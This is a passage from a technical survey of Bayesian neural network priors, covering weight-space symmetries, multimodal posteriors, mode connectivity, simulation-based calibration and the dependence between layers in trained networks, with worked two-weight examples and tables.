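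*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) multiplies the training loss by a factor proportional to the width. The Gaussian prior then no longer dominates the data, and the features adapt even at infinite width. But this scaling raises the likelihood to a power that grows with the width, as though each observation were repeated more times in a wider network. The posterior therefore differs from the one Hron and colleagues studied.

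*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) treats mean-field scaling as the main alternative to the Gaussian process regime. (This "mean field" describes networks with very many units, and differs from mean-field variational inference.) In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the data reweight the prior distribution P⁰ of each unit:

dP ∝ e^(−g) dP⁰

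The units collectively determine the function g, which favours useful units over useless ones. In general the limit is a mixture of several such solutions, as de Finetti's theorem suggests, because units that are exchangeable under the prior remain exchangeable under the posterior.

*Beyond NNGP* (2026) derives feature learning differently, using large-deviation theory, which measures how fast the probability of rare outcomes falls as a system grows. It uses this theory to find the functions on which the posterior concentrates. Both the mean-field and large-deviation analyses use a prior with independent Gaussian weights, so independence alone does not prevent feature learning.

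### Tails by depth

At finite width, independent Gaussian weights do not produce Gaussian units beyond the first layer. In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) proved that the tails of a unit's prior distribution become heavier with every layer. They measured this with a tail parameter θ, where the probability of a value beyond x falls roughly like exp(−x^(1/θ)). A unit in layer ℓ has θ = ℓ/2, so the tails are Gaussian in the first layer (θ = 1/2) and exponential in the second (θ = 1).

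The tails are heavy for the same reason as in the two-weight network. Each unit in the second layer sums products of Gaussian weights and random first-layer outputs, and the largest values occur when both are large. Each further layer adds another factor. The theorem assumes an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does, so it does not apply to bounded functions such as tanh, whose units keep tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

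The theorem is consistent with the Gaussian process limit because it concerns extremely large values at a fixed width. How much of the distribution is visibly non-Gaussian depends on the width. The last three columns of the table below give the fourth moment divided by the squared variance for the weighted sum that a unit receives in a ReLU network without biases. This ratio is 3 for a Gaussian.

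| Layer | Tail parameter θ | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.15 | 3.02 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 6.75 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 10.1 | 3.47 | 3.05 |

The tail parameter is the same at every width, but at width 1,000 a modeller would need a huge number of draws to notice it.

After the first layer, units in the same layer are also dependent, although their weights are independent. They receive the same inputs, so they tend to be large together. Vladimirova and colleagues proved that powers of two units in the same layer never have a negative covariance, and that the covariance is zero in the first layer. If the example network had two outputs, they would be uncorrelated, but their squares would have a correlation of 0.06. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs are independent Gaussians with a common variance, which is random because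 it depends on that layer's values. The coin-toss layer has the same kind of dependence, but here it comes from independent weights.

### Wide networks with dependent weights

Under the default prior, a network's outputs become independent at infinite width, so a classifier with ten outputs becomes ten unrelated Gaussian processes. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list this as one of three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. The others are the lack of hidden features and the mismatch with trained weights, which show dependencies and heavy tails. The third drawback needs careful interpretation, because trained weights reflect the data as well as the prior.

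Lee and colleagues studied a prior in which unit j has its own random variance λⱼ, which all its outgoing weights share. The weights of one unit are dependent, while different units remain independent. Four choices of λⱼ for a layer of m units show how much the details matter:

- With an inverse gamma distribution of mean 2/m, the limit is the same Gaussian process as for independent weights. The individual variances average out, and no unit stands out.
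- If λⱼ is 1 with probability 2/m and 0 otherwise, the number of active units in the limit follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The infinite network then works with about two hidden units.
- With a beta distribution that has most of its probability close to zero, infinitely many units remain active but their variances fall off exponentially from the largest to the smallest.
- With the horseshoe, in which √λⱼ has a heavy-tailed half-Cauchy distribution, the outputs themselves follow a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite.

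In the last three cases, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random kernel, some units keep a noticeable influence, and the outputs stay dependent. The inverse gamma case shows that dependence between weights is not enough to produce influential units or dependent outputs. Dependence is also not necessary for influential units, since Neal obtains them from independent Cauchy weights, a few of which are always large enough to matter. The outputs are then still independent unless the weights leaving the same unit depend on one another. The default prior therefore makes units negligible because its tails are light, and leaves outputs unrelated because its weights are independent.

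Caporali and colleagues placed a single random variance on the whole last layer. In their model, σ² has an inverse gamma distribution with parameters a and b and sets the scale of both the last-layer weights and the observation noise. They proved that, with k training examples, the posterior of the wide network converges to a Student-t process with 2a + k degrees of freedom. The mean prediction is the same for every value of σ², because signal and noise scale together, and the kernel changes only in overall size. The random variance therefore does not restore feature learning. It does let the data adjust the width of the error bars, through the factor

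[ 2b + yᵀ(K′ + I)⁻¹y ] / (2a + k)

Here K′ is the kernel on the training inputs with σ² divided out, and the term in y is large when the targets are unlikely under the prior. The proof requires b to exceed at least 1.5 times the sum of the squared targets. The targets can then supply at most a quarter of the numerator, so the theorem covers only cases where the prior largely sets the scale.

Apollonio and colleagues derived the posterior for the prior with one variance per unit. With Gaussian noise, the posterior is a mixture of Gaussians in which the outputs are dependent and no longer identically distributed. The derivation assumes that the random covariance matrix of the outputs on the training inputs is invertible. The prior that leaves about two units active does not meet this condition except on the smallest datasets, because two units cannot produce an invertible matrix for, say, twenty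 inputs.

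## Why the posterior has many peaks under a one-peaked prior

Weight settings that compute the same function have the same likelihood. If the default prior also gives them equal density, whenever one of them is a peak of the posterior, so are the others. The two-weight network is small enough to work out its peaks by hand.

### Two weights and one measurement

Take f(x) = w₁w₂x again, with standard normal priors on both weights, and suppose that a measurement at x = 1 gives y = 2, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

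−2(2 − w₁w₂)² − ½(w₁² + w₂²)

The first term measures the fit and the second comes from the prior. At a peak, the derivatives with respect to both weights are zero:

4(2 − w₁w₂) w₂ = w₁,  4(2 − w₁w₂) w₁ = w₂

One solution has both weights at zero. In any other solution, the factor 4(2 − w₁w₂) must be 1 or −1. If it is −1, the weights have opposite signs but a product of 2.25, which is impossible. If it is 1, the weights are equal and their product is 1.75, so the peaks are at (1.32, 1.32) and (−1.32, −1.32). The slope at the peaks is 1.75 instead of the measured 2 because larger weights have a lower prior density.

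The log posterior is −1.875 at each peak and −8 at zero, so the posterior density at each peak is e^6.125, or about 457, times the density at zero. Zero was the prior's only peak, but it is now a saddle, where the density rises if the two weights move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. For a measurement y with noise variance s², the ratio of the peak density to the density at zero is exp((y − s²)²/2s²), provided that y exceeds s². Ten measurements with a mean of 2 have the same effect as one with noise variance 0.025, and they raise the ratio to about 10³⁴.

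Each weight has a posterior mean of zero, so a network with both weights at their means would predict 0. The Bayesian prediction at x = 1 is about 1.7 because it averages the outputs instead of the weights.

### How the default prior treats each symmetry

The two peaks are copies of each other, related by flipping both signs. *Connecting the Dots* states the general rule that two weight settings have the same posterior density if they compute the same function and have the same prior density. The log density of the default prior depends only on the sum of wᵢ²/σᵢ², so a weight-space symmetry produces equally high copies of a peak if it leaves this sum unchanged.

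**Permutations.** Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the sum unchanged, because weights in the same layer have the same variance in both forms of the default prior. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and the example network, with three such layers, has about 8 × 10⁴⁷³. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) gives a number on the order of 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers.

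Some of the copies counted here may coincide. If 20 of the 100 units have all their weights at zero, swapping them changes nothing, so only 100!/20!, or about 4 × 10¹³⁹, copies are distinct. The symmetry also depends on the prior treating all units alike, so a Gaussian centred on the weights of a trained network, such as the *probly* prior for ImageNet, breaks it.

**Sign flips.** Some activation functions, including tanh, are odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a). Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias then flips the sign of its output, and flipping the signs of its outgoing weights cancels the change. The squares of the weights stay the same, so the default prior preserves this symmetry too. A layer of 100 tanh units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, which together with the permutations makes about 10¹⁸⁸ copies. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*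 (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of these symmetries to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who showed in 1990 that a cone-shaped part of the weight space contains a copy of every network.

ReLU is not an odd function, so if the hidden unit in the two-weight example uses ReLU, flipping the signs of both weights changes the network's function. The posterior then has only one peak, at (1.32, 1.32).

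**Positive rescaling.** For any α > 0, ReLU(αa) = α ReLU(a), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. If A and B are the sums of the squared incoming and outgoing weights, this rescaling changes their total from A + B to α²A + B/α². The default prior therefore breaks the symmetry, and its density is highest at one particular scaling. The linear unit in the two-weight example can also be rescaled. Doubling one weight at the peak and halving the other keeps the slope at 1.75 but reduces the posterior density to 14% of its peak value.

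Rescaled copies therefore form a continuous ridge with one highest point, rather than separate peaks. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) describes the posterior of a ReLU network as an infinite mixture over such scalings, weighted by the prior density. The ridge does not shrink to a point as data accumulate. Infinitely many measurements of a slope of 2 would fix the product w₁w₂ at 2, but among posterior draws with positive weights, 90% would still have w₁ between about 0.83 and 2.41, because only the prior limits its size.

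### The posterior as a mixture of copies

Laurent and colleagues turned these symmetries into a formula. They chose one standard version of each network, with the units in a fixed order and the incoming weights of each unit scaled to length 1, and wrote the posterior as

p(w | D) = (1/|Π|) ∫ Σ_π p(w̃ = T_π(T_λ(w)), λ | D) dλ

Here w̃ is the standard version, T_π reorders the units, T_λ rescales them, and |Π| is the number of permutations. Every permutation contributes equally to the mixture, while the contribution of a scaling depends on the penalty. Two weights in the same position in different units therefore have identical distributions, so plots of one weight at a time cannot show that the units compute different functions.

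In one experiment, 10,000 small networks, each with two hidden units, were trained to separate two clusters of points. A plot of the two output weights showed the main peak twice, mirrored across the diagonal. Removing the permutations of the hidden units removed the duplicate.

However, they use "posterior" to mean the distribution of the weights at which stochastic gradient descent ends up, and they derive the equal weighting of permutations from the random starting weights. The exact posterior under the default prior has the same permutation symmetry, but because the prior treats all units alike. The two distributions may differ in other respects.

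Laurent and colleagues then asked whether weight decay removes the freedom to rescale. The minimum-mass problem is to find the rescaling of a network's units that minimizes the sum of squared weights. For a single unit whose incoming weights have a squared length of 4 and whose outgoing weights have a squared length of 1, the best rescaling makes both squared lengths 2, which reduces the sum from 5 to 4. In deeper networks the scalings interact, because a weight between two hidden units depends on the scales of both. Laurent and colleagues proved that the problem is convex in the logarithms of the scales and has exactly one solution.

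A network at the highest point of the posterior must already have minimum mass, since rescaling it would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the fit. Yet when researchers trained many copies of OptuNet, a network with only 392 parameters, on MNIST handwritten digits with weight decay, all of them ended above their minimum mass. The training settings suggest that weight decay acted too slowly. In the limit of small steps, only weight decay reduces the difference between the squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. At the learning rates and decay coefficient they used, it would remove only about a third of that difference over the whole run. This is evidence that ordinary training stops short of the MAP weights, not that the Gaussian prior leaves the scale undetermined.

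### Copies of one function and peaks with different functions

Averaging over all 100! orderings of a layer of 100 units gives exactly the same prediction as averaging over one of them, so a method that covers a single copy of the network well can ignore the rest without changing its predictions. Rügamer (2026) gives a limiting case in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, where the posterior consists of equally probable points, one for each permutation of the same network. The weights are then uncertain, but the variance of the predictions is zero. Rügamer argues that the posterior of a one-layer ReLU network with exactly as many units as it needs approaches this form as data accumulate. This is right about the predictions, but the exact posterior would also stay spread out along the rescaling ridges.

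Peaks where the network computes different functions do matter. Two weight settings with equal prior and posterior densities can compute different functions, because the likelihood depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. *Connecting the Dots* is therefore wrong to state the converse of its rule, that such settings must compute the same function.

A counterexample is the two-input network f(x) = w₁w₂x₁ + w₃w₄x₂, with standard normal priors and one measurement, y = 2 at x = (1, 1), with noise variance 0.25 as before. The posterior density is highest wherever the slopes w₁w₂ and w₃w₄ are non-negative and add to 1.75, with equal weights within each product. All these weight settings have the same prior density and fit the measurement equally well, but their predictions at the new input (1, 0) range from 0 to 1.75.

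In this network, the best settings form a connected plateau. With one more layer, f(x) = w₁w₂w₃x₁ + w₄w₅w₆x₂, they split into separate peaks. Three equal weights that produce a slope p have a sum of squares of 3p^(2/3), which grows more slowly than p. Putting the whole slope on one input therefore has a higher prior density than sharing it between two. The posterior has peaks where the first slope is 1.79 and the second is 0, and others where these values are swapped. At the input (1, 0), the first group predicts 1.79 and the second predicts 0. The density between the groups drops only to 57% of its peak value, but no symmetry connects them.

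Fisher and Marzouk constructed such solutions on a larger scale. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, they built 1,000 versions of the first layer, all designed to explain the training data equally well. Their method uses several ways of changing the weights without affecting the fit. For example, if a unit receives negative sums at some training inputs, the ReLU outputs zero there, so those sums can change as long as they stay negative, but the same change can alter the output at a new input.

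The 1,000 candidates produced predictions with several distinct peaks, even when the number of training examples equalled the width, where Fisher and Marzouk's earlier experiment with random draws had usually found a single peak. The predictions also became more spread out as the inputs, units and training examples increased in proportion. They conclude that symmetries are not the only source of multiple peaks. The construction is guaranteed to work only when there are no more training examples than inputs. They also assigned the prior probability to the 1,000 candidates directly, so the experiment does not measure how much probability the default Gaussian prior gives to such solutions.

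Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks independently on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and measured how much pairs of networks disagreed on test images. The disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, so the chance of training two nearly identical functions was extremely low. Similar pairs were more common among the much smaller OptuNets. Independent training thus finds different functions, not just reordered copies of one, but disagreement alone does not prove that the networks sit on separate peaks.

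The same study compared approximation methods that use one training run with versions that combine ten. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions, in this case each method's samples and the weights of the 1,000 trained networks.

| Method | Distance, one run | Distance, ten runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, ten runs |
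|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at prediction time | 4.5 | 0.7 | 69.3% | 75.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9.0 | 6.1 | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| SWAG (a Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Laplace approximation | 5.7 | 0.6 | 70.7% | 75.2% |
| Deep ensemble | | 0.0 | | 75.9% |

Ten runs did better than one for every method, which fits the view that different runs contribute different functions. The distances to the reference distribution are weaker evidence, because that distribution is itself a set of independently trained networks. Deep ensembles therefore have a distance of zero by construction. The dropout and Laplace versions treat only the last layer as uncertain, so ten runs of either are close to a deep ensemble. A small distance also does not guarantee good predictions. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ten-run Laplace approximation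 had a distance of 0.5 but an accuracy of only 34.4%, compared with 65.4% for the deep ensemble.

### Extra units connect the peaks

In the two-weight example, every path from one peak to the other crosses a point where one of the weights is zero. The slope w₁w₂ is then also zero, so the fit is as bad as at the saddle. Adding a second hidden unit makes it possible to avoid such points. With f(x) = (w₁w₂ + w₃w₄)x and the same measurement, the posterior is highest where w₁ = w₂, w₃ = w₄ and w₁² + w₃² = 1.75. These points form a circle. The two original peaks, with the second unit's weights at zero, are opposite each other on this circle, and the density stays constant along the circle from one to the other.

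Rügamer describes the corresponding effect in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let ω be all the incoming and outgoing weights of one unit. For any c between 0 and 1, two units with weights √c ω and √(1 − c) ω together compute the same function as the original unit. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, so the default prior has the same density for every split, whereas positive rescaling can change the density.

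Suppose that a function needs two units, A and B. In a network with exactly two units, the arrangements (A, B) and (B, A) are separate peaks. In a network with three, gradually moving A into the empty unit changes (A, B, 0) to (0, B, A). Moving B into the first unit then gives (B, 0, A), and moving A into the second gives (B, A, 0), which is the original arrangement with A and B swapped. All six arrangements of A, B and the empty unit lie on one closed loop of constant posterior density. A factorial count therefore overstates the number of separate peaks in overparametrised networks.

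A path of constant density can still have bottlenecks where there is little volume around it. According to Rügamer, who builds on work by Kobialka and others, when two units split one function in a network with five inputs, their shares follow a Beta(3, 3) distribution. The arrangements meet only where a share is zero, and one of the two shares falls below 1% in only about 2 of every 100,000 draws. Samples from networks with up to 40 units, for a function that needs five units, closely matched the predicted distribution.

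### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Before this analysis, researchers had found low-loss paths between independently trained networks empirically, a property called mode connectivity. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits two groups, led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov, with first constructing these paths at large scale, in 2018. The paths were curved, and researchers later asked whether straight paths would also have low loss. *BUMP* (2026) measures this with the loss barrier, the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the average loss at its ends. In the two-weight example, the barrier in negative log-likelihood is 7.875.

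Networks that share the early part of their training often have almost no loss barrier between them, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts. Networks with different starting weights usually do have one, and permutations may be the cause, since the units of the two networks are in unrelated orders. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the conjecture that, once the units are suitably reordered, there is no loss barrier between most trained solutions. If this is true, reordering could reduce the number of peaks in the posterior and make it easier to approximate, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out.

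Support for the conjecture is substantial but depends on certain conditions. *BUMP* reports that Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) removed the barrier by matching the units of one network to those of the other. This works for sufficiently wide networks, and *Beyond Structural Symmetries* cites a 2024 proof for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In other cases, the intermediate network's hidden-layer signals lose variance even after matching, and researchers have to rescale them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) argues for matching with a wider class of transformations than permutations.

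*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that sufficiently wide networks are linearly connected even without reordering, once the softmax temperature is recalibrated. Ryum and Kang (2026) tested whether this carries over to BNNs in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*. They trained mean-field posteriors for ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times its normal width, then moved in a straight line from the means and standard deviations of one posterior to those of another. Greater width lowered the barrier for the single network at the mean weights, but the barrier for the Bayesian average stayed large.

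The cause is a loss of signal. The weights of two independently trained wide networks are nearly unrelated, and at the midpoint between them each hidden layer's squared output is only about a quarter of its usual size. The random variation of the weights stays the same, so it is about four times as strong relative to the signal. Shrinking the standard deviations along the path, to half their size at the midpoint, reduced the barrier at 32 times the normal width from 1.59 to 0.72. These posteriors are mean-field approximations, so the experiment does not directly show how the exact posterior behaves. Ryum and Kang report that Rossi and colleagues (2023) found almost no barrier for the Bayesian average after reordering the units.

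Low loss at every point of a path is also weak evidence that the posterior puts much probability near the path. Two independent draws from a standard normal prior over 10,000 weights are each about 100 from zero, but their midpoint is only about 71 away. The prior density is higher at the midpoint by a factor of about e^2500, yet the prior probability of being about 71 from zero rather than 100 is lower by a factor of about e^965, because there is so much less volume at that distance. A straight path between two typical posterior draws can therefore have low loss and high density throughout and still cross a region with almost no posterior probability. A path that curves around zero at a constant distance avoids this problem.

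A connected region of weight space can contain networks that make different predictions. In the example with two inputs, the plateau is connected, and the predictions on it differ by up to 1.75. Fisher and Marzouk leave open whether their solutions share one low-loss region after reordering, and note that such a region would contain considerable functional diversity.

### When the prior merges peaks

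The prior can also merge peaks. *Connecting the Dots* plots the posterior of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and the number and shape of the high-density regions change with the prior variance. In the two-weight example, if both weights have prior variance τ, the slope at the peaks is 2 − 0.25/τ, and the two peaks merge at zero when τ falls to 0.125.

| Prior variance τ | Slope at the peaks | Density at the peaks, relative to zero |
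|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 2,440 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 457 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 7.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 or less | 0 | 1 (a single peak) |

In this example, a prior narrow enough to merge the peaks also ruins the fit. At τ = 0.25, the valley between the peaks is shallow, but the slope is already half the measured value. Adding a hidden unit connects the peaks without this loss of fit, so widening the network is a more useful way to connect them than narrowing the prior. More data make the peaks harder to merge. With ten measurements averaging 2, they would remain separate until τ fell to 0.0125.

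In real networks, *Connecting the Dots* found that the pattern of posterior samples differs between layers. The researchers ran ten sampling chains on a seven-layer network and plotted two randomly chosen weights from each of several layers. The samples formed separate clusters in the first layer, spread out and overlapped in deeper layers, and became concentrated again in the last layer. The researchers conjecture that the inputs and outputs constrain the outer layers, while the units between them are freer to exchange roles.

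The overlap in deeper layers is only suggestive, because plots of two weights can hide separate peaks. Suppose a posterior has two Gaussian peaks with the same standard deviation in every direction, and their centres differ by a tenth of that standard deviation in each of 10,000 weights. The centres are then ten standard deviations apart, so the peaks are clearly separate, but any plot of two weights would show only one.

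## How layers depend on one another once data are seen

In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, weights that are independent under the prior also become dependent under the posterior. With the earlier measurement, y = 2 with noise variance 0.25, their correlation rises from zero to 0.79, because the product is now likely to be near 2 and the weights therefore tend to share a sign. If the measurement were −2, the correlation would be −0.79. If it were 0, the weights would be uncorrelated but still dependent, since w₂ would have to be small when w₁ was large. The mean of w₁²w₂² would then be 0.11, compared with 0.32 if the weights were independent.

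In any network with hidden layers, weights in different layers depend on one another once data are seen, because the likelihood involves products of weights from successive layers. In the example network with three hidden layers, each path from an input to the output contributes a product of four weights, so whether a value of one weight fits the data depends on the weights in the other layers.

Weights in the same layer become dependent too. In a network without hidden layers, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one measurement at x = (1, 1), again with noise variance 0.25, constrains only the sum of the weights. Their posterior correlation is therefore −0.8, whatever the measured value.

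### The average-posterior test

An independent prior leads to dependent posteriors, so dependence in one posterior does not refute the prior. As in the discussion of peaks, the exact condition is that the posterior, averaged over datasets drawn from the model, equals the prior. If a researcher repeatedly draws weights from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and draws new weights from the posterior, the pooled posterior draws follow the prior, so their weights are independent.

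The pooling matters, because averaging the posterior covariances alone gives a different answer. The covariance of two weights in the pooled draws has two parts:

Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = E[Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ | D)] + Cov(E[wᵢ | D], E[wⱼ | D])

In the network without hidden layers, the two weights have a covariance of −0.44 within each posterior. Their posterior means both rise and fall with the measurement, and the covariance of these means across datasets is +0.44. These two covariances cancel exactly, although the weights have a strong negative correlation in every posterior.

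Statisticians use this identity to check software. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, call the pooled distribution the data-averaged posterior, and treat any difference between it and the prior as a sign of an error in the computation or the code. They explain that one dataset is not enough for this check, because an extreme draw can make correct code look wrong, or code with inflated variances look right. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) traces the idea to John Geweke, who compared moments of the two distributions in 2004, and describes later work that compared their covariance matrices. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to use the same identity to correct badly calibrated intervals as well as detect them.

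The identity holds for every prior when the datasets are simulated, so it cannot show that a prior is unsuitable. Testing the prior requires real tasks instead. If the weights are still dependent after the posteriors are pooled over many real tasks, that is evidence against a prior with independent weights. For example, if every task in some field resembled the measurement y = 2, the pooled weights would keep their correlation of 0.79, and a prior with positively correlated weights would describe that field better.

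Zero correlation after pooling would not be enough to support independence. If half the tasks gave 2 and half gave −2, the pooled correlation would be zero, but the mean of w₁²w₂² would be 3.1 instead of the 4.5 required by independence. A mismatch can also come from the wrong prior variances, the wrong likelihood or an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

A match can also be uninformative. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that a faulty method that returned the prior would pass the software check. Similarly, if the data contain little information about the weights, the posterior stays close to the prior on every task, whether or not the prior is good.

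Trained weights are an imperfect substitute for pooled posterior draws. A trained network is one point in weight space, at best near a peak of the posterior. Fifty copies trained from different random starting weights still share one dataset, so any structure they have in common may come from that dataset. The training algorithm also creates dependence among the weights.

### Balanced layers

The clearest example of dependence created by training concerns the sizes of adjacent layers. Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, the training loss L stays the same when a unit's incoming weights a become αa and its outgoing weights v become v/α. Its derivative with respect to α is therefore zero, which at α = 1 gives

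a · ∇ₐL = v · ∇ᵥL

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, |a|² changes at the rate −2a · ∇ₐL and |v|² at the rate −2v · ∇ᵥL. These rates are equal, so |a|² − |v|² stays constant. If the squared lengths start at 0.01 and 0.02 and training raises the first to 3.01, the second must rise to 3.02.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the difference between the squared norms of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights constant. This holds for any differentiable loss in networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU units. Summing over the units shows that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers is also constant, including for convolutional layers. Small starting weights make the initial differences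 small, which they use to explain why the layers of trained networks usually have similar magnitudes. For gradient descent with finite steps, they proved approximate balance only for the simpler problem of factorising a matrix into two.

This dependence would remain after averaging over any collection of tasks, because it follows from the algorithm and not from the data. It is not evidence against the prior, because exact posterior draws do not follow the law. For example, when the data fix the product of the two weights at 2, gradient flow from a small positive start ends near (1.41, 1.41), but posterior draws also include points such as (0.83, 2.41), where the squared weights differ by 5.1.

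### Alignment with other layers

Du and colleagues proved that if two adjacent layers have no nonlinearity between them, gradient flow keeps the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant. With small starting weights, W₂ᵀW₂ is therefore close to W₁W₁ᵀ, so the second layer responds most strongly to the directions in which the first layer has its largest weights.

This has a consequence for how the first layer relates to the network's output. Consider the average gradient outer product: take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over the data. For a linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x with balanced layers, it equals

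W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

W₁ᵀW₁ is thus the square root of a quantity that involves both layers. Under the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product in trained networks generally.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the power in this relation is 1/L for linear networks with L layers and balanced starting weights. If the starting weights are unbalanced, the relation emerges over time when training includes weight decay. The paper also constructs nonlinear networks that fit the training data arbitrarily well but violate the relation. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, 2024) traces the correlation observed in nonlinear networks to the weight changes made by stochastic gradient descent, which align each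 weight matrix with features that describe how the output responds to the sums reaching that layer's units.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative to the ansatz for any weight matrix in a network trained with weight decay. The reasoning behind such a relation needs only that training has converged, so that the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero. Let hᵢ be the input to a layer for training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ, and let σ² be the prior variance that corresponds to the weight decay. Then

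W = −σ² Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ,  and so  WᵀW = −σ² Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

The inputs hᵢ depend on the earlier layers and the gradients gᵢ on the later ones, so the equation relates each layer to all the others. It holds at every peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with independent weights. In the two-weight network, w₂² and the right-hand side both equal 1.75 at the peak. The default prior therefore predicts that converged networks will have aligned layers, so finding this alignment is not evidence against that prior.

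Experiments also show that weight decay strengthens the alignment. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) tested six proportionality relations between weights, activations and gradients in a six-layer fully connected network. All six held strongly when weight decay was large. When it was small, at least one forward relation and at least one backward relation still held strongly.

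### The rainbow model

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose an explicit probability distribution for the weights of trained networks, in which rotations link the layers. They start from an earlier observation that when wide networks are trained on the same task from different starting weights, their hidden units differ, but the inner products between the hidden activations for different inputs are nearly the same. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation (possibly with a reflection). For the next layer to compute the same thing in both networks, its weights must undergo the same rotation as the activations.

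In the Gaussian version of the model, the weights of layer j are

Wⱼ = Gⱼ Ĉⱼ^(1/2),  with  Ĉⱼ = Âᵀ Cⱼ Â

The entries of Gⱼ are independent standard normals, and Cⱼ is a covariance matrix that all the networks share. The rotation Â, which matches the previous layer's activations to a common reference, depends on the weights of the earlier layers, so Wⱼ depends on them too. Given those weights, the weights of different units in layer j are independent. If Cⱼ is the identity, the rotation does not change the distribution of Wⱼ, and the layers are independent, as they are in a randomly initialised network and under the default prior. In this model, layers are dependent only when Cⱼ has more variance in some directions than in others.

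Guth and colleagues tested the model on scattering networks, image classifiers that have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine channels. They estimated the covariances from a trained network with seven hidden layers, then sampled new weights one layer at a time, rotating each layer to match the one before. At the largest width, the sampled networks classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 89% after retraining the final classifier, compared with 92% for the trained network. Covariances and rotations together therefore preserve most of the accuracy. However, accuracy alone is not a very sensitive test of the model, because one untrained convolutional kernel has reached 90%, although most methods based on fixed convolutional kernels score below 83%.

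Training increased the variance of the weights along a few directions and otherwise left the arrangement of the units almost unchanged. Dividing out the learned covariance nearly recovered the random starting weights. The part of the trained weights that looks like independent Gaussian noise is therefore largely left over from initialisation, so it is not evidence for a Gaussian prior.

The Gaussian version fails in narrow networks, and on ImageNet it is inadequate at the widths people use in practice. It also depends on the fixed filters, because the filters that ordinary convolutional networks learn do not fit a single Gaussian. Guth and colleagues checked the rotations only through the covariances and did not test whether the units of a layer are independent beyond the Gaussian case.

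The resampled networks imitate networks trained on one dataset, so the dependence between their layers is compatible with a prior that has independent weights, unless the same dependence appears across tasks.

### Structure that recurs across tasks

Guth and Ménard, who also worked on the rainbow model, looked for such recurrence in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024). They compared image classifiers trained on different natural-image datasets, using an architecture with frozen spatial filters to set aside the correlations inside filters. They aligned the hidden activations before comparing the weights. The main directions of the channel weights were similar across datasets well beyond the first few layers, though the resemblance was weaker than for spatial filters.

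If this result also held for posterior draws, it would count against independence between layers. In the rainbow model, Cⱼ would stay roughly the same across tasks while the rotation varied across networks. Knowing a network's first layer would then be enough to work out which directions in its second layer have the most variance, even without knowing the task. But the evidence comes only from weights trained by gradient descent on natural images.

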